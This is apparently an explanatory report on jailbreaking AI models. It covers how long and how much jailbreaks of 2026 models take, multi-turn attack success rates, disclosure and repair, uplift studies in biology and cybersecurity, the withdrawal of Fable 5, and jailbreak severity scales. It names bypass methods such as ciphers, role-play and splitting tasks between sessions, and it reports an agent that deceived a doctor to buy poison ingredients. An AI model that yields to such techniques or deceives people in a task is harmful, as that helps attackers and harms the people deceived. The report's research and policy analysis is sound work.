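The time needed to jailbreak a system had risen sharply in some cases. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes of expert work, and jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The experts used a publicly known weakness on the first system but had to invent a new attack for the second. Part of the gap therefore exists because the 10 minutes excludes the time others had spent finding that weakness.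 The gap still reflects a real difference in difficulty, since a system that resists every published method is harder to attack.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI (2025) reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. A company's report of strong biological safeguards may therefore be accurate even when users are posting offensive answers from the same model. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak, and open-weight models were about 15 times as easy to jailbreak as closed ones.

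AISI and Gray Swan found that differences in models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks taken from a public contest (R² = 0.097). Models with higher scores tended to be more resistant (a correlation of about 0.31), as one might expect if more capable models better understand what a user is trying to do. But Davies regards this effect as small beside the 40-fold difference in attack time. He and AISI attribute most of the progress to the effort companies put into defences, such as extra classifiers and targeted training.

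That explanation fits the gaps between subjects particularly well, because a model's general ability is the same whether the question is about biology or another subject. The R² is weaker evidence because it comes from one contest and one measure of ability, which Davies calls flawed. It also can't show what would happen if a company made a model more capable and changed nothing else.

Attack time is also a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges, because it depends on luck and on who is attacking. AISI's team has become more skilled over the years, so a system that took it seven hours to break in 2025 may be better defended than one that would have taken it seven hours in 2023. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, at least where determined people keep trying.

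### What the 2026 models cost to break

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. An attacker could break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, and $24 was enough in the subject where Grok was weakest. FAR.AI failed in every attack it ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

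The result for GPT-5.6 Sol looks odd beside AISI's findings from the same month, which OpenAI published in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, some of which worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits. The experts often needed only hours to develop these jailbreaks, and a few hours of expert time would normally cost much less than $14,000.

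Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had given AISI privileged access to its system, which an ordinary attacker would lack and which probably sped up the work. OpenAI had also tried to block the reported jailbreaks by the time it published the card, almost three weeks before FAR.AI published its results. The attackers also differed, and FAR.AI's figure is only the cost up to which its own attacks failed, so a team with better ideas might still succeed for less.

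In November 2026, contestants in a Gray Swan contest tried to jailbreak 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and in 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and six for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Hours, dollars and success rates can't be converted into one another, so no one can combine these results into a single ranking. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. Still, the differences between models are very large on every measure. An attacker who doesn't need a particular model can choose the one that is easiest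 to jailbreak among those capable enough for the task.

### Several turns instead of one

A user whose first request fails can keep talking to the chatbot. Conley and Chang at Cisco tested how much this helps on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made a total of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 longer conversations, where the attacker could reword a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. Cisco published the results in May 2026. The table shows attack success rates for seven of the models.

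| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

GPT-5.4's failure rate was nine times higher in longer conversations than on single prompts. A buyer who looked only at the single-prompt results would have thought it about as safe as Claude Opus 4.5, but in longer conversations it failed more than twice as often as Opus. Turning on reasoning halved Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in longer conversations, so a developer who switches it off to save time or money may make jailbreaks much easier without realising it.

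The Amazon models moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that the number of turns wasn't the only difference between the tests. The tests seem to have used different mixes of requests, and Cisco's team deliberately included many single prompts known to work well. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found a more consistent pattern. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, two to ten times as often as single prompts, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

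In the 2026 study, Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters that a finished product might add, so a real user would probably succeed less often. But they measured success per attack, and the average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack is probably higher than the rates in the table.

Press coverage made the results sound more specific to biological weapons than they were. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline adds that success rates reached 88%. That number matches the overall rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in the original study, not a rate for biological weapons, and the study covered subjects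 as varied as murder, forest exploitation and attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions.

### Finding a method and copying one

Expert hours measure how hard a jailbreak is to discover, but using one that someone else found may take only a minute. If a universal jailbreak takes an expert seven hours to develop and 1,000 people copy it, that is about 25 seconds of expert work per person. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack, but novices can skip that work if they find a working prompt online.

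Some jailbreaks can also be copied from one product to another. The CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that handles reports of software flaws, described two in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One worked on eight chatbot services and the other on seven, with almost the same wording on each service.

A user who copies a public prompt may have to adapt it to her own request, and she won't necessarily know whether the answer is right. Popular prompts also tend to become less effective because companies can find them as easily as users can. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, jailbroke every chatbot product it tested, but found that the once-famous DAN prompt worked less well than before, while storytelling still worked well. One product was also still vulnerable to an old technique for making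 a model reveal its training data, so companies don't always fix even well-known weaknesses.

Many offenders don't seem to need expert methods. In *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, Mascellino (2026) reports on logs of attackers' prompts read by Talos, Cisco's threat researchers. The attackers got past safeguards by splitting a task between sessions or claiming ownership, presumably of the systems they were targeting. The logs are better evidence of what criminals do than a laboratory contest is, but they can't show how many others tried the same methods, failed and gave up.

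Making jailbreaks hard to find still gives defenders time. AISI points out that building an AI system with any given ability gets cheaper every year, so a dangerous ability will eventually reach systems with weak safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models can delay the point at which that ability becomes cheap and easy to misuse. Defenders can use this delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to repair software or prepare in other ways.

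### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

A researcher who discovers a jailbreak can give the company a chance to fix it before anyone copies the method, by telling the company first and leaving the details out when publishing. In 2023, Wei and colleagues sent their early results to OpenAI and Anthropic and withheld the prompts for their strongest attacks.

Companies that work closely with their testers can fix jailbreaks quickly. OpenAI reproduced the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that AISI reported and added safeguards against them by the model's public launch. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique that Amazon researchers had used on Fable 5.

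Such repairs may not last. AISI expected further red-teaming of GPT-5.6 to find similar jailbreaks. Stanislav Fort, who founded the AI security company AISLE and used to work at Anthropic, told Kahn that fixing the flaws AISI found was necessary but blocked only those specific attacks. In ordinary software, a programmer can often find and correct the faulty line behind a vulnerability. A jailbreak has no such line, so the company has to train the model or filter on examples and hope that the training carries over to other wordings. With an open-weight model, the company can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

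Companies are harder to reach when the researcher has no arrangement with them. The CERT Coordination Center notified most of the affected companies about two jailbreaks on 6 March 2025 and published its warning 50 days later. The warning says various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But of the seven companies whose responses it lists individually, only DeepSeek had provided a statement. DeepSeek called the first jailbreak a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and the warning lists DeepSeek as unaffected by it.

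Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. They want AI companies to adopt the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity developed decades ago. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff look for jailbreaks, so he knows the problem first-hand and also has an interest in better treatment for people who report them.

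A dispute with Anthropic in the second half of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has fixed a jailbreak. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives a security researcher's side of the dispute. In July, he and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon's CERT team described seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, he tried one of them again and found that Claude was still vulnerable to the same prompts. He says the company didn't answer his reports.

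If his account is right, the fix either never worked or stopped working. It could have stopped working because a company may replace a model several times a year, and a fix made to one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next. "Resolved" might also mean only that Anthropic had closed the report, perhaps because it considered the jailbreak minor. The researcher's test doesn't show which of these happened. Anthropic could avoid the first two problems by running every reported prompt against each new version before release, which takes little work once the prompts are on file.

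## How much a jailbreak gives its user

A company that calls a jailbreak minor is claiming that the user gained little from it, and the chatbot's compliance doesn't show whether that is true. Suppose a customer gets a bakery's chatbot to give her a recipe for the bakery's ginger biscuits after it first refused. The recipe may have the wrong amount of flour. Even if it is correct, it gives her nothing she couldn't have bought if the bakery sells a cookbook that includes it.

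A jailbreak does harm only if the model complies, the answer is good, and the answer gives the user uplift, meaning she does better at the task than she would have with what was already available. Attack success rates mostly measure compliance. In June 2026, a dispute about uplift took one of the most capable public models out of use for more than two weeks.

### What the disguise costs

A jailbreak often gives the model extra work. The model may have to decode a cipher, stay in character and write its reply in code, all while answering a hard question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse the answers become. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and marked what came out:

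`JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil`

BaseUtil is the share of questions the model answered correctly before the researchers made it refuse. JailUtil is the share of correct answers out of all the answers the jailbreak obtained. The tax is the drop from BaseUtil to JailUtil, divided by BaseUtil, so a drop from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. JailUtil doesn't count refusals, so an attack that seldom works can still have a low tax.

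Across the eight attacks tested, the tax ranged from near zero for many-shot jailbreaking to over 90% for attacks in which another model keeps rewriting the request. The tax on those attacks is probably high because the rewriting changes the question as well as its tone. But the tests used Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old models.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on five newer Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real products. Nineteen hid the request in a cipher. The researchers asked harmless multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences, taken from five existing tests. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of putting the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker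 would.

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker who wants good answers has reason to jailbreak the strongest model available instead of looking for a weaker one that complies.

Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken mainly because they are better at reading ciphers. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, models that decoded a question correctly were much more likely to answer it correctly (a correlation of 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Role-play and similar tricks reduce accuracy only slightly in models stronger than Haiku.

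Jailbreaks lowered scores more on tests of reasoning than on tests of recall. The average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions where, without a jailbreak, reasoning raised a model's accuracy by 25 percentage points. It was 12.0% on a biology test where reasoning added only one point. This pattern is suggestive at best because it comes from only five tests. Longer jailbreak prompts also caused larger losses, which fits the idea that disguising the question uses capacity the model needs to answer it.

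The automated technique that AISI introduced in February 2026 got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of test requests and lowered Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks also lower scores only slightly, but they are of little use to an attacker today because they do not get past current classifiers.

Multiple-choice tests also understate how much jailbreaks degrade a model, because a model that can no longer work out the answer can still guess. On questions with four options, a model that falls from 60% to 40% has lost a third of its score but more than half of its advantage over guessing. In a small pilot where the model worked as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. The researchers, who all work at Anthropic, conclude that a company arguing that its model is safe should not rely on jailbreaks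 to make the model's answers worse. This is reasonable even if the true losses are larger than they measured, because an attacker can choose whichever jailbreak degrades the model least.

### Good instructions and failed experiments

A correct answer may still be useless to someone who can't act on it. To measure uplift, meaning how much a chatbot helps its user, researchers give one group a chatbot and another only the internet, then compare what the two achieve.

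AISI asked people without scientific training to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who used the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than this odds ratio suggests. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the corresponding figure for the chatbot group would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

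A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on biology problems at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with models beat the experts, who had only the internet and no more than half an hour per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have.

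About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the dual-use information they needed despite the models' safeguards, so a jailbreak would have added little for them. The sample was small, though, and ten people did all the written and multiple-choice questions.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then tested whether such models help beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

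Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received no instructions and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

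The companies' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so it measured roughly what a user would gain from a jailbreak that removed the filters without making the answers worse.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without did, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

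So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Low numbers don't explain the whole difference from AISI's result, however. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, about 25% of the group with models would have finished, almost four times the rate in the other group. The upper limit of the trial's 95% interval for that ratio was 2.62. The bottom of AISI's range, 2.8 times the odds, would give a ratio of about 2.5, just inside the interval. Models therefore probably had a smaller effect in the laboratory than on paper.

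Both results can be true because writing a protocol is only one part of producing a virus. A beginner also has to keep cells free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy. These skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. When the work required exact DNA sequences and reagents, the models often supplied wrong ones, and beginners have difficulty noticing such mistakes. Some beginners also made limited use of the models. Of those with access, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

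Neither experiment used the models of late 2026, which may be better at supplying sequences or coaching a beginner. Experts and experienced forecasters had overestimated the trial's completion rates, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would accompany it.

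### What the filters hold back in cybersecurity

A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers. A model with the right tools can do much of the work itself, so the user's lack of practical skill matters much less than it does in a laboratory.

Models have improved quickly at cybersecurity tasks. AISI found in its December 2025 trends report that they completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. Measured by how long a human expert would need, the length of the tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

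Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cybersecurity work on the company's generally available models. Mythos 5 gives some idea of the abilities these safeguards restrict. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations can use it. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

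A jailbreak might not give its user all of this. An attacker would need a jailbreak that keeps working through a very long task, and the pilot by Zhu and colleagues suggests that jailbreaks do the most damage in such tasks. But some of the jailbreaks that AISI found for GPT-5.6 lasted through long tasks, so a company can't rely on that obstacle.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with filters meant to block use of the hacking abilities it shared with Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon got past those filters and obtained a list of software vulnerabilities, with code to exploit one of them.

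According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon then told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models.

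Officials asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter placed both models under export controls, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The controls applied abroad and to all foreign nationals in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

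David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, set out the administration's case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating the public model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, but Sacks thought that anything letting people operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

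Officials also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. They told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had brushed off their first warnings. They had told it that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI and security. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Another told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

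Anthropic disputed most of this. A source close to the company said it had refused nothing, had reached the White House within 15 minutes, and had heard no details in the first call. The company also said the government had explicitly approved the release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about and that other public models could find without any bypass. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no company could release a new model.

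Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the legal powers it relied on were never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

Anthropic said in its defence that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own model card as reporting that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak unlocked too few abilities to count as universal, but it would still weaken the impression that testers had found only trivial gaps.

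### What the tests showed

The technical disagreement was about how much the Amazon technique gave its user. Anthropic tested this by giving the same problems to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Haiku 4.5, reproduced it.

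This is strong evidence that the answers in the report gave no uplift, because anyone could have got them elsewhere without a jailbreak. It is weaker evidence that the technique can't give any. Amazon's researchers might have stopped at easy vulnerabilities when the same approach would have found hard ones, and a company testing its own product has an interest in the result. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. That would change this assessment, but the published accounts give no example of an attack that only a Mythos-class model could have produced.

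Anthropic says the government's own testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes their view, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Fable 5 had been dangerous to leave online.

The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with the new classifier to block Amazon's technique. If Anthropic's tests were right, that classifier mostly stops Fable 5 from doing work that other models will do on request, so it hinders attackers little. It also blocks more of programmers' requests by mistake.

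### Scoring the next one

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in early July published the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The scale adds up scores on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many kinds of attack it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. Applied roughly to the Fable 5 case, the criteria give very different results depending on whose account is right:

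| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since weaker models do the same | Very large, up to the full abilities of Mythos |
| Breadth | Low: finding some simple flaws and demonstrating one exploit | High: many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Simple to prompt, but the user would still have to build most of an attack | High, since the model could do most of the work |
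| Discoverability | High: testers found it within days | High: six companies found a workaround within days |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The result was low because Anthropic classes any finding without capability gain as informational, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use. This rule is sensible, because an easy way to get something freely available harms nobody. It also makes the result depend almost entirely on the first criterion, capability gain, which the two sides disagreed about.

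Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two simpler examples: a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a standard tutorial example of a database attack rates CJS-0.

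Measuring a jailbreak against the help already available can lower its severity score even as the total danger grows. If one company releases a capable model with weak filters, jailbreaks of every other company's model score as less severe, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The lower scores may still be accurate for each jailbreak.

CNAS proposed a rival set of criteria four days before Anthropic announced its own. Three of the CNAS criteria, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. CNAS also proposed that the government reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. In June, those checks would have tested Anthropic's main argument before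 the order instead of after it.

Anthropic still describes its scale as an early draft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* adds that the partners are looking for a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. There has been more progress on reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic now has an unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the programme unusually open but want the same for biological and other jailbreaks. Most other companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

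The security newsletter Resilient Cyber welcomed the scale but doubted that the companies being scored should own it. Its article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, whose writer helped found a competing project at the security group OWASP, draws on two decades of experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Organisations used CVSS to decide what to fix first, although it ignored whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and what the affected system did. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because a technique that makes a customer-service chatbot misbehave could do far more damage in a model that controls a company's servers.

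## Why a chatbot that can do more can serve more crimes

The harm a jailbreak can cause depends on what the chatbot can do once its safeguards fail. If it can only write text, a user can get a fraudulent letter from it but still has to find the victims, send the letter and collect the money. If it can also search the web, send email and make payments, it may carry out the whole fraud at the user's request.

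A chatbot's functionality is the range of tasks it can and is allowed to perform, including those that require tools. Companies add functions because customers want them, but the same functions can let the chatbot complete crimes that it could previously help with only in part.

### The parts of functionality

A company can extend a chatbot in five ways:

| Part | What it covers | Example from the bakery |
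|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skill | What the model knows, and how well it reasons, writes and programs | Scaling a recipe up for 300 guests |
| Kinds of media | The forms of input it can take in and the forms of output it can produce | Answering the telephone in a spoken voice |
| Tools | The programs it can operate | Searching the web or sending email |
| Permissions | The accounts, files and money it may use | The customer list and the bakery's bank card |
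| Autonomy | How long it works before a person has to approve something | Ordering a month's supplies unattended |

An agent needs both tools and a good deal of autonomy, and the two depend on each other. An email tool is of little use to a chatbot without permission to use an account, and giving it a bank card is riskier when it can place 40 orders before anyone checks.

Changing only the tool a model uses can greatly change how many harmful tasks it completes. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models 52 harmful tasks on an isolated computer, such as switching off its firewall, and used a program to check whether they succeeded. The models tried the tasks once by typing commands and once by using a mouse and keyboard on an ordinary desktop. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 54% with typed commands and none on the desktop, although it refused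 about as often both ways (44% and 42%). GPT-5 completed 42% with typed commands and 21% on the desktop, also with similar refusal rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed around 90% either way, so the choice of tool may matter less as models get better at using a screen.

### Scope, frequency and severity

The claim that more capable chatbots serve more crime may be about scope (more kinds of offence become possible), frequency (people commit offences with chatbots more often) or severity (each offence does more harm).

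Suppose a company adds a voice imitation function to its chatbot. The scope of possible crimes grows if a user can now impersonate a victim's relative by telephone. Frequency grows only if people make such calls, and severity grows only if victims lose more money than they would have lost to a fraudulent letter. The three can also change separately. For example, better translation might help existing swindlers write to many more people without making any new kind of fraud possible.

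A chatbot's capabilities determine the range of crimes it can serve. How often those crimes happen and how much harm they do also depend on how many people want to commit them, how well their targets defend themselves and how likely the police are to catch the offenders.

### How a new function completes an offence

Many crimes consist of ordinary tasks done for an illegal purpose. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of its 110 harmful agent tasks with a lawful task on a similar topic. In one pair, the agent finds a web host and writes the code for a simple shop, which sells illegal drugs in the harmful version and handmade crafts in the lawful one. An agent that can build one shop can also build the other, which is another example of the dual-use problem.

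Offences also tend to need several steps. A swindler who writes a convincing letter, for example, still needs a way to collect the money. The tasks in AgentHarm use between two and eight tools each, 3.5 on average, but these figures don't measure real crime, because the researchers deliberately wrote tasks that needed more than one tool.

A new function can make a crime possible when combined with functions the chatbot already has. Finding addresses, writing letters and making payments are each harmless in themselves. But if payment was the only step of an offence that a user couldn't get from the chatbot, adding it lets the user carry out the whole offence with the chatbot.

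One jailbreak may unlock every function behind the same safeguard. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a jailbreak written for chatbots, adapted it slightly for agents, tuned it mainly on a single example, and tested it on tasks in 11 categories, from fraud to harassment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 85% to 17%. On the tasks it did not refuse, it scored 82%, the same as on lawful versions of those tasks, so the jailbreak had barely reduced its abilities. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B still refused 92% of the tasks. A narrow jailbreak may also unlock only one function, and a company can put a separate check on each function.

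Finally, an agent can carry out on-screen tasks that a chatbot can only explain. Instructions help only users who can follow them, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to models did not significantly help beginners finish the core tasks. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of real phones. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, invented a medical history, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and paid for a restricted product, all without the user having to deceive the doctor themselves.

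### A model with six functions

A small model shows how quickly scope can grow. Take six functions: writing text, imitating voices, making images, searching the web, sending messages and making payments. Now imagine 20 offences, each of which needs exactly three of these functions, with one offence for every possible set of three. A chatbot with *n* of the functions can complete

`C(n, 3) = n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) / 6`

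offences.

| Functions the chatbot has | Offences it can complete | Offences added by the latest function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 |

If each offence requires three functions, every new function adds more possible offences than the one before because it can combine with every pair already there. Five functions form ten pairs, so a sixth adds ten possible offences. Doubling the functions from three to six raises the number of possible offences from one to 20, and removing any one of the six would halve that number.

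How the number of possible offences grows depends on how many functions each offence needs. If each needed only one, every new function would add one offence, for a total of six after six functions. If each needed five, the total would also be six, but the first four functions would enable none, the fifth would enable one, and the sixth would enable the other five. Someone who tested the chatbot after each addition would see almost no danger until the last.

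Real offences aren't spread evenly over sets of functions. Sending messages is probably part of far more frauds than making images, so giving a chatbot the ability to send messages would matter more. The model explains why possible offences can multiply faster than functions, but it can't measure how many real ones a particular function makes possible.

### Three objections

Lawful uses multiply in the same way. If every set of three functions also allows a lawful task, the sixth function makes ten more lawful tasks possible, and the unlawful share stays the same. The list of possible offences still grows, but this isn't evidence that a chatbot does more harm than good, because the list of useful tasks grows too and is probably much longer.

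People could also already do many of the missing steps themselves. Suppose a woman can write, search the web, send messages and make payments, but can't imitate voices or make convincing images. She could commit four of the 20 offences without a chatbot, so a chatbot with all six functions would let her commit 16 more. It would add all 20 for someone with two or fewer of the skills, and none for someone with all six. Criminals can also hire helpers or buy software.

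A new chatbot function widens the range of offences that one person can commit alone, most of all for people with the fewest skills of their own. It will seldom make possible an offence that nobody could commit before, because somebody already had the skill. The function helps only with work done on a computer, so if an offence also needs a laboratory or a lookout, the user still has to find one.

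The number of kinds of crime a chatbot could help with doesn't measure how many crimes people will commit with it. Most people with a chatbot don't want to defraud anyone, and some who do are afraid of being caught. A chatbot with six functions might lead to no crimes, while one with three might help thousands of people commit the same offence.

### Whether refusals carry over to action

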